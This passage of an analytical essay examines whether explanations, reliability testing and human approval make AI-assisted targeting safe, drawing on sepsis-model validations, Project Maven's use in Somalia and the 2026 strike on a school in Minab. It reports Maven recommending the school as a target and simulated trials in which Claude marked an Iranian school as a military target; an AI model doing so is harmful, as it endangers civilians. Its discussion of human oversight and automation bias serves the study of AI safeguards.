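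### Saying how reliable the advice is

A system can also help people catch mistakes without giving any reasons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and traffic light were based on the average judgement of three other kinds of language model. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, but the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

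Cohen and colleagues found something similar in their visual puzzles. If people had accepted the AI's answer whenever it gave one option a clearly higher probability than the next, and kept their own answer otherwise, their accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers worked out this rule afterwards from existing answers, so it still needs a proper test.

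A red light on the warehouse would tell the officer to look harder without showing her where. An explanation shows her where to look, but it is usually worded just as confidently when it is wrong. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same professionals and cases.

### An experiment that would settle it

Each existing trial leaves out something important. Qazi and colleagues planted errors but did not vary the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues varied the explanations but relied on the mistakes GPT-4 happened to make. Cohen and colleagues measured both a and r, but only on puzzles and test questions. In several experiments, between 40% and 50% of the advice was wrong. People who see mistakes that often have good reason to become suspicious, so they may catch a larger share of them than an officer whose software is wrong 7% of the time.

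A better experiment would use intelligence officers and past nominations that soldiers had later confirmed or refuted on the ground. Every officer would see the footage and the score, and would have eight minutes. Chance would decide which of four groups she joined:

1. Officers who see nothing else.
2. Officers who also see how often the software has been right in similar conditions.
3. Officers who also see the software's reasons, which engineers have tested for faithfulness by changing the inputs.
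4. Officers who also see reasons that look just as good but don't belong to the case.

The last group shows whether officers use the content of the reasons or merely respond to being given some. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this test, in which researchers shuffled the factors and their weights in the software's explanations and gave the shuffled explanations to clinicians without telling them.

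To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in r from 0.30 to 0.45, researchers need about 160 wrong nominations in each group. Wrong nominations would make up 7% of the total, as in real use, so each group needs about 2,300 nominations, or 58 officers judging 40 each. Because some officers are better than others, 100 per group would be safer. An army with 100,000 people using a single platform can spare 400 of them for a few days.

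The researchers should report a and r separately, both for sites the officers could see clearly and for sites under cloud. If the genuine reasons raised r no more than the mismatched ones, the army would have no grounds for requiring output explanation as a safeguard against mistakes, and should show its officers the software's record instead. If the genuine reasons helped only where the footage was clear, they would be worth having there as a guide to where to look, but officers would do better without them when a site was under cloud.

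## Can reliability be shown for the conditions of use?

Where explanations don't help officers catch mistakes, an army has to show them the software's track record instead. The philosophical case for relying on a proven system assumes that someone can produce such a record and that it still holds where and when the officer uses the system. Hospitals can often check whether it does, but armies usually can't, partly because nobody goes back to inspect the buildings after a strike.

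### How many clean trials

Suppose testers try the software on n cases and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest failure rate that testers can't yet rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

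Some claims need far less testing. In the earlier calculation, a strike was worthwhile only if more than 95% of such nominations were right, and 59 trials without a mistake would show that. Software that is wrong 3% of the time meets this standard, but it has only a one in six chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake. To have an 80% chance of proving that it meets the standard, the army would need about 630 trials.

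Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. The 3,000 clean trials would show that fewer than one nomination in 1,000 was a clinic or a school, but an army at war can make 1,000 nominations quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, with Maven Smart System helping to identify the most important ones. At a rate of one in 1,000, 13 of those targets would be clinics or schools. A single strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people.

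The formula also requires independent trials from the conditions of use. Three thousand pictures of 60 buildings are closer to 60 trials than to 3,000, because software that misidentifies a building from one angle will probably misidentify it from the next. And 3,000 summer trials put no upper bound on the failure rate in winter. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, Maven's algorithms in 2024 could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% in snow. An army that wanted the one-in-1,000 assurance for each of ten combinations of weather and terrain would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

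### What a score of 0.87 should mean

Testers can also use the record to check the software's scores. Software is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine out of ten outputs scored at 90% are correct. The officer's software gave scores that were too low, since 930 of 1,000 nominations scored near 0.87 were right. The army could correct this by displaying 93% for nominations with those scores.

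That correction might not work in another province. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. The model still ranked patients well at a new location, scoring nearly 0.90 on the scale used for the heart models. But it greatly overestimated risk there, with only about 61 cases occurring for every 100 it predicted. A hospital that used the model only to decide whom to see first might not have noticed the error, but one that treated everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would have treated many patients needlessly.

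A good average can also hide poor accuracy in a subgroup. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations were in open country and 776 of those were right, while 200 were in towns and 154 of those were right. The total is still 930, but the software is right 97% of the time in open country and 77% of the time in towns, and the officer's warehouse is at the edge of a town.

### A sepsis alert at four health systems

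Hospitals find out what happened to most of their patients, so they can look for problems like these. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's scores with what happened in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each first tuned the model on their own patients.

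Its ability to rank patients ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan developed sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory.

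Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before that result came back. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them received a useful alert, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

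Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the northeastern United States. It scored 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so ranking them low could raise the model's overall score, but doctors need more help with the patients they admit. A score of 60 also didn't mean a 60% risk. At any threshold, no more than half of the patients who scored above it had sepsis.

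The results also depended on how sepsis was defined. 5,832 patients had sepsis under the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 did under the one used for US hospital quality reports. The model scored 0.89 under the first definition, 0.94 under the second and 0.85 under a third.

Doctors' reactions to an alert can also distort the record. Under the research definition, a patient counts as infected if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts both could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

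The supplier's figures are a poor substitute for this work. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, mostly first versions, performed worse in hospitals than the company had reported, and that results varied widely. An army should expect the same of a supplier's system until it has run its own tests.

### Which group the warehouse belongs to

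The patients Dutta and colleagues studied each belonged to several groups, and the model performed better for some groups than for others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a single event can belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

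For the warehouse, the officer could cite the record for the whole province (93%), for towns (77%), or for sites that nobody could confirm from imagery (85%). Suppose 12 earlier nominations were in towns, under cloud, with lorries after midnight, and ten were right. Those cases resemble the warehouse most closely, but with only 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. If she keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only this warehouse and have no record.

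*A Unifying Perspective* argues that this is not a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) replies, in effect, that people would first have to know which groups matter. Anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration within groups.

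Repeated use makes the problem more manageable. Nobody can measure the probability that a particular building holds weapons, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that people can measure the average over a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can therefore reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, but not for an isolated prediction. For example, if two models disagree about 500 buildings, investigators can check those 500 and see which model needs correcting.

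This helps the army more than it helps the officer, who must decide about a single warehouse. Before testing, the army should list the groups that matter, such as towns, cloud and each type of sensor, and tell her to use the lowest rate among the groups with enough cases. In this example that is 77%, which is too low for a strike but high enough to justify a drone flight. This rule will sometimes be too cautious, but if the army could choose the group after a mistaken strike, it could always find one with a better record.

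### What war does to the evidence

Until now the example has assumed that investigators checked all 1,000 nominations. Suppose they could check only 400, mostly in territory the army later captured, and found that 372 of those (93%) were right. If the other 600 were all wrong, the software's accuracy would be 37%, and if they were all right, it would be 97%. Statistical methods can't narrow that range without an assumption about the unchecked buildings.

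Even an inquiry into a strike may not connect its result to the software. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said that Maven helped identify that night's targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. But a spokesperson told Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official meant. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and reports that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. In Somalia, the US command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104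 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

The enemy can also influence which cases the software has to handle. Suppose a certain kind of roof covering makes the software miss a weapons store, and one building in 1,000 has it. Testers would probably need thousands of trials to notice. If an armed group discovers the fault, it can put that covering on every store it owns, and the rare failure becomes common. Random sampling can't account for this, so the army also needs people whose job is to fool the software.

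Updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, the count of clean trials returns to zero whenever developers change the model. If a new version arrived every month and each needed 3,000 checked cases, the army would have to check 36,000 a year. Running every version on the same set of old cases takes less work. *AEGIS* demonstrates this with a sepsis model and a fixed set of 4,067 patients. Its rules reject a version that catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases and raise an alarm if the data drift too far. For the army, a fixed set could reveal an update that does worse on old cases, but not one that fails on a kind of building the set doesn't contain.

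Wong and colleagues could make a better comparison because the old sepsis model kept running in the background after the hospitals switched to the new one. Both scored the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. An army could also keep its old model running after an update and send investigators first to the buildings on which the two versions disagreed.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Project Maven

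In December 2017, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced Maven Smart System, introduced software in Somalia that marked people and vehicles in drone footage. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records to examine what happened to civilians afterwards. Airwars builds its list of US strikes from official statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and internal military documents that journalists have obtained (The Intercept, 2020). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, originally gathered much of the pre-2019 material.

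The analysis compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last row follows by division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
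| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher rate of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153. But with so few strikes, a gap of that size would appear about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

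The analysis can't show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before the software arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Those changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths. Maven could have too, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can separate Maven's effect from that of the policy changes.

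It isn't even clear how much the troops used the software at first. According to Katrina Manson's history of the project, reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the special operations troops in Somalia initially found the software useless and disconnected it. Later they found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the strikes in the "after" column may therefore have had nothing to do with Maven.

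Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. But these figures might not show a reduction even if there was one, because the looser rules could have hidden it. A better comparison would be between strikes that began with a Maven detection and strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could make that comparison only if it had recorded which strikes began with a Maven detection.

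Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows how hard it is to say what the software should have got right. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat, on his way home with two friends, lost an arm, and both friends died. The military rejected his claim. A tester counting vehicles would have scored the detection as correct. Officers can therefore have an excellent record of how well the software finds vehicles without any record of how often the people inside were fighters.

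### Whether test results can stand in for an explanation

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, worries that software may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He doesn't settle whether reliability can be shown for the conditions of use, but he expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they may need to set a minimum for each use. He thinks the minimum for a decision to use a nuclear weapon might have to be ten out of ten. Testing alone could never establish that, because even after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

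For ordinary uses, test results can show how often software is right in the conditions testers sampled, whatever its reasons. Bad reasons become dangerous when conditions change. Suppose the officer's software recognises weapons stores mainly by the guards at the gate. It would do very well in a province where only armed groups post guards, and badly in the next one, where flour merchants hire them to stop theft. Testers who had never visited the second province would have no warning of this. But if an engineer discovered that the software relied on guards, she would know to test it on flour merchants' stores.

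Even a rough explanation can suggest where the software is likely to fail, and a test can measure how often it does. The officer doesn't need to see the explanation, as long as the testers have used it to choose their cases.

Boothby thinks tests should reproduce the kind, sources and quantity of data that the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. If the army later changes how it intends to use the system, it needs new legal advice. These sensible conditions would stop an army from relying on a record from another province. He also thinks testers must have a complete list of everything that can make the system go wrong, from bias and enemy hacking to deception by the AI. No tester could complete such a list for a system that nobody understands, so the army can only keep adding to it and keep the software out of untested conditions.

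### What the army would have to check

An army could start with a silent trial like the one Dutta and colleagues ran. The software would nominate targets for several months while officers worked without seeing the nominations. Beforehand, the army would freeze the version, list the groups that matter and write down what counts as correct. In the warehouse case, a nomination would be correct only if the building held weapons, not because someone later struck it. Investigators who hadn't seen the scores would then establish what was in a random sample of the nominated buildings. They would also sample buildings the software passed over, since the nominations alone can't show how many weapons stores it missed.

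The checks would have to continue once officers started using the software. Suppose investigators visit 200 randomly chosen nominations a month, including ones that officers rejected. At an error rate of 7%, they should find about 14 mistakes. Suppose also that the army suspends the software whenever they find 22 or more. If the error rate is still 7%, this will happen needlessly about one month in 40. If the rate doubles, the army has about a 90% chance of detecting the change within a month. The sample would be too small to detect a rare disaster, so the army would have to investigate every report of a struck clinic or school separately.

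Each strike record would also need to show whether software nominated the target and, if so, which version did so and what score it gave. The Pentagon could report the results in the reviews of civilian harm that Congress already requires. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that in the latest review the Pentagon accepted responsibility for those deaths in Yemen. If the Pentagon identified in these reviews which strikes began with a software nomination, Congress could compare those strikes with the others.

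Investigators can visit 200 buildings a month only where the army controls the ground. Elsewhere the army may have to rely on informants, later surveillance or whatever its soldiers find if they advance, and these will leave many cases unresolved. If it can't check even a fair sample in a province, it can't show that the software is reliable enough there to justify a strike. It could still use the nominations to decide where to send drones, and every flight that settled what was in a building would add a case to the record.

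## Does human approval stop bad recommendations under time pressure?

An army that can't check how well its software has performed in a province may still use it there, on the grounds that a person has to approve every strike. This protects people only if the officer rejects bad nominations, and she has eight minutes for each one. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag. She might accept the warehouse nomination because the score looks high, or overlook children in the footage because the software drew no box around them.

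### Workload, speed and rank

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments for them and was usually right. Students without it noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while students with it noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention. They also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though gauges in front of them that they knew to be accurate showed the instructions were wrong.

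People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked volunteers to steer and manage fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of them. A busy officer therefore tends to stop checking software that is consistently right 93% of the time. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

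Making people answerable for their decisions helps somewhat. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer such errors when they expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some practical support to the strict view of professional responsibility, even where its argument about reasons is weak.

People who must decide quickly have little time to check a recommendation against other evidence. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

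Armies can also create time pressure for themselves. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender software marked. Others said the main check was whether the target was a man, which would have caught a mistake only when the software had marked a woman. The officers understood the system to be wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently.

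Rank affects who speaks up. When the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 airline accidents in 1994, it found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake in 31 of them. The captain was usually flying, so the person who needed to object was usually of lower rank. An intelligence officer who doubts a target that her general wants destroyed is in the same position, and objecting is harder when the software agrees with the general.

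In the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer less careful than no course. But the participants were civilians, and no lives were at stake.

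Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, and his colleagues have surveyed American cadets and senior officers about their trust in military AI. Such surveys measure trust rather than reliance, so they don't show how often officers would approve a bad nomination.

### The school in Minab

Human approval failed on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to the base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade before the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

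The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst flagged changes at the building in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry, which listed it as a naval facility. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know it was a school.

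The entry then reached Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the military's internal review. They said military records still labelled the site a Guard facility and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Preparing such lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

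*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program. Maven suggests targets, helps to rank them and works out the fuel and munitions needed. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder cites reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not known whether Claude had any part in selecting the target in the school strike. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran.

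People had several chances to catch the error. Reviewers normally recheck each planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared these images with older ones. It remains unclear whether anyone used the optional process for vetting the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

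Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a more serious allegation from CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its version needs caution. If the allegation is true, the problem at that point was less people's trust in a machine than their authority to dismiss its warnings.

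On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab started calling parents to come and collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile hit. A teacher who survived told reporters that it hit at around 11:16 and that a second hit less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026).

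Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives Airwars's full range as 157 to 168 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157. In April, the Minab prosecutor announced 156 deaths, including an unborn child, replacing the figure of 168 in earlier Iranian reports. A UN communication in July still cited information that at least 168 people had died. Higher figures also appeared early. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) attributes "at least 175" to Iran's ambassador to the UN, and the Arms Control Association gave more than 170 in May.

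### Human error or too much trust in Maven

*Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported that by 11 March American investigators had attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". The New York Times wrote that officials had examined whether an AI model or other software was to blame. A week later Albergotti reported that neither was. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had missed the changes in the imagery and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades.

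In September, Bloomberg partly blamed the way people used the software. Its sources agreed that the records were wrong, but said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

The two accounts are compatible on most points. An analyst's note never reached the database, the database fed Maven, and people who might have questioned the result accepted it. The accounts differ on whether Maven helped put the school on the first day's list or only displayed a target already there. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their version deserves more weight. But "too much confidence" is a general remark about some staff, and it doesn't establish that whoever reviewed this site would have checked a list typed by a colleague more carefully.

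Albergotti also suggests that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in later simulated trials by Vals, which evaluates AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69% to 72% of the time. How much this counts against Albergotti's suggestion depends on what information the model had. A model that receives only the old classification can hardly do better than the reviewers did, but if it has evidence of a school and still marks it as a target, the model itself is at fault.

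The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its investigation, which began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release them. On 23 October, the findings were still unpublished, with no release date. By comparison, after a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

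### Which requirement would have exposed the error

Suppose Maven had met the demand for output explanation by accurately showing a reviewer that it recommended the site because the target database listed it as a Guard facility. She would have understood this at once and probably felt more confident, but the explanation would have helped only if it had also shown that the imagery was seven years old.

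Understanding the model would have helped slightly more. A reviewer who knew that Maven relied on a database that people updated by hand would have had a reason to distrust old entries in general, but not this one in particular. An interpretable model would not have saved the school either, because a points table would also have awarded points for "Guard facility". In the pneumonia case, readable rules exposed something wrong that the model had learned from accurate records, but in Minab the record itself was wrong.

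The need for warranted reliance might have prompted the army to run a fresh check. It could have drawn a random sample of entries that nobody had updated for years and compared them with recent imagery. If it had checked 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still have been 1%, or ten wrong sites in a list of 1,000. The army would still have had poor grounds for striking old targets without looking at them again, but the check would not have singled out the school.

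Independent reasons would have been most likely to expose the mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and a reviewer could also have found it by searching for the site by name or comparing two satellite images. But the reviewers may have believed they already had their own reasons, because they could look at a picture and see a building inside a Guard compound, which fitted the label. A requirement for independent reasons is useful here only if those reasons don't depend on the same records as the recommendation, whether or not the reviewer obtained them through the software.

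The age and source of the data therefore explain the misclassification much better than the model's workings do. Outdated data also contributed to an earlier disaster that involved no AI. In May 1999, American forces mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav military supply office and bombed it, killing three people. The embassy had moved three years before, but the databases that officers used to check for protected sites still had its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target tried to raise the alarm but didn't stop the strike.

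Maven's main contribution in Minab was probably speed. Staff who spend hours on a target list have more chances to ask when anyone last checked a building. The case is also a poor example of unavoidable time pressure, because the school had been in the same place for over a decade. Reviewing 1,000 planned targets for eight minutes each would take about 133 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 17 people.

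### Central Command's changes

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then Central Command had begun to change its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use, but it still can't correct the official database. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

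These changes address the right fault, but nobody has published figures on how often the new flags are right, and the flags could create automation bias by leading reviewers to check only flagged sites. Suppose a list contains ten schools and clinics with outdated labels, and the software flags seven. Reviewers who check only those seven will miss the other three. That is an improvement if they missed six before the flags were added, but a decline if they missed two. The army can't tell whether the flags help without measuring how well its reviewers did before.

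A simpler measure would be to show the date of the latest imagery beside every nomination and block any site that nobody has checked within, say, 30 days. This doesn't depend on anyone being alert. But if CNN's report is right, commanders could override such a block as easily as they bypassed the earlier warnings, so the software should record who overrode it and why.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

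Experiments give some support for making people decide before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision first, or had to ask for the advice, than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements less. But in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first may make people less willing to reconsider it.

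Having reviewers form their own opinion first would have achieved little in Minab if they had based it on the same label and the same old imagery. A better version would show the reviewer recent pictures of a building and have her write down what she thought it was used for before she learned that the database listed it as a naval facility. If she answered "school" or "can't tell", the site would go back for more work. This is easier for planned targets than for the officer's warehouse, because pictures of planned targets are available days in advance.

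An army could test whether hiding the label works by giving the same sites to reviewers who see the label and reviewers who don't, and including known schools that it has deliberately mislabelled as bases. Hiding the label works only if it helps reviewers catch a larger share of these schools without making them reject many real bases.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer may not stop more bad recommendations. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulator followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone, and missed as many of the events that the automation didn't flag. Each person may assume that the other is checking.

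Shared data also limit how many mistakes a second reviewer can catch. Suppose ten targets on a list are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches 40% of the mistakes that recent footage reveals but none that exist only in the database. If footage reveals all ten, between three and four remain on average after both reviews. If it reveals only two, almost nine remain, and a third reviewer with the same screen would still leave more than eight.

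The second reviewer should therefore have different information and, as far as possible, not know what the first one decided. The civilian-harm specialists could have filled this role, since they look for schools and clinics while target developers look for bases. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff cuts there had ended its work updating the lists of protected sites. A reviewer also needs the power to stop a strike without first persuading the commander, who would otherwise win any disagreement by rank. An army could test this arrangement by counting how many mislabelled sites only the second reviewer catches over several hundred trials. If there are almost none, the second review adds little.

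### Limits on targets per hour

Limiting how many nominations the software sends per hour gives officers more time to review each one. Six officers who spend eight minutes on each nomination can review 45 an hour. If the software sends them 200, they have less than two minutes for each. The army can cap nominations at 45 an hour, find more officers, or accept that most nominations will get only a glance. More officers may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

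A cap can let moving targets escape. If 60 of the 200 nominations are missile launchers that will leave within the hour, a limit of 45 lets at least 15 go, and some of those launchers may kill people. The army could set the cap by type of target, with a strict one for buildings that have stood for years and a looser one for launchers that reviewers can recognise quickly.

Extra time is also useless if officers spend it on something else. Experiments on workload show that people catch more failures when they have less to do, but they don't measure how many minutes a targeting decision needs. An army could test this by giving reviewers the same mix of right and wrong nominations at two, four, eight and sixteen minutes each. If reviewers catch 30% of the mistakes at two minutes, 60% at eight and 62% at sixteen, a rule that gives them eight minutes per nomination is worthwhile, but extending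 it to sixteen probably isn't.

### Planted errors

Airport security has long used this last remedy. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she found it, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In laboratory searches by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The team later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also did worse when weapons were rare. They improved after a brief run of images in which weapons were common and they received feedback.

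In targeting, planted errors would keep officers alert and measure r, the share of wrong nominations they reject. If one nomination in 20 is a plant and an officer judges 40 a shift, she sees two plants. Ten officers would see 100 in a five-shift week, enough to estimate their combined r to within about ten percentage points. The officers would also get quick, clear feedback, which the handler model requires and real strikes rarely provide.

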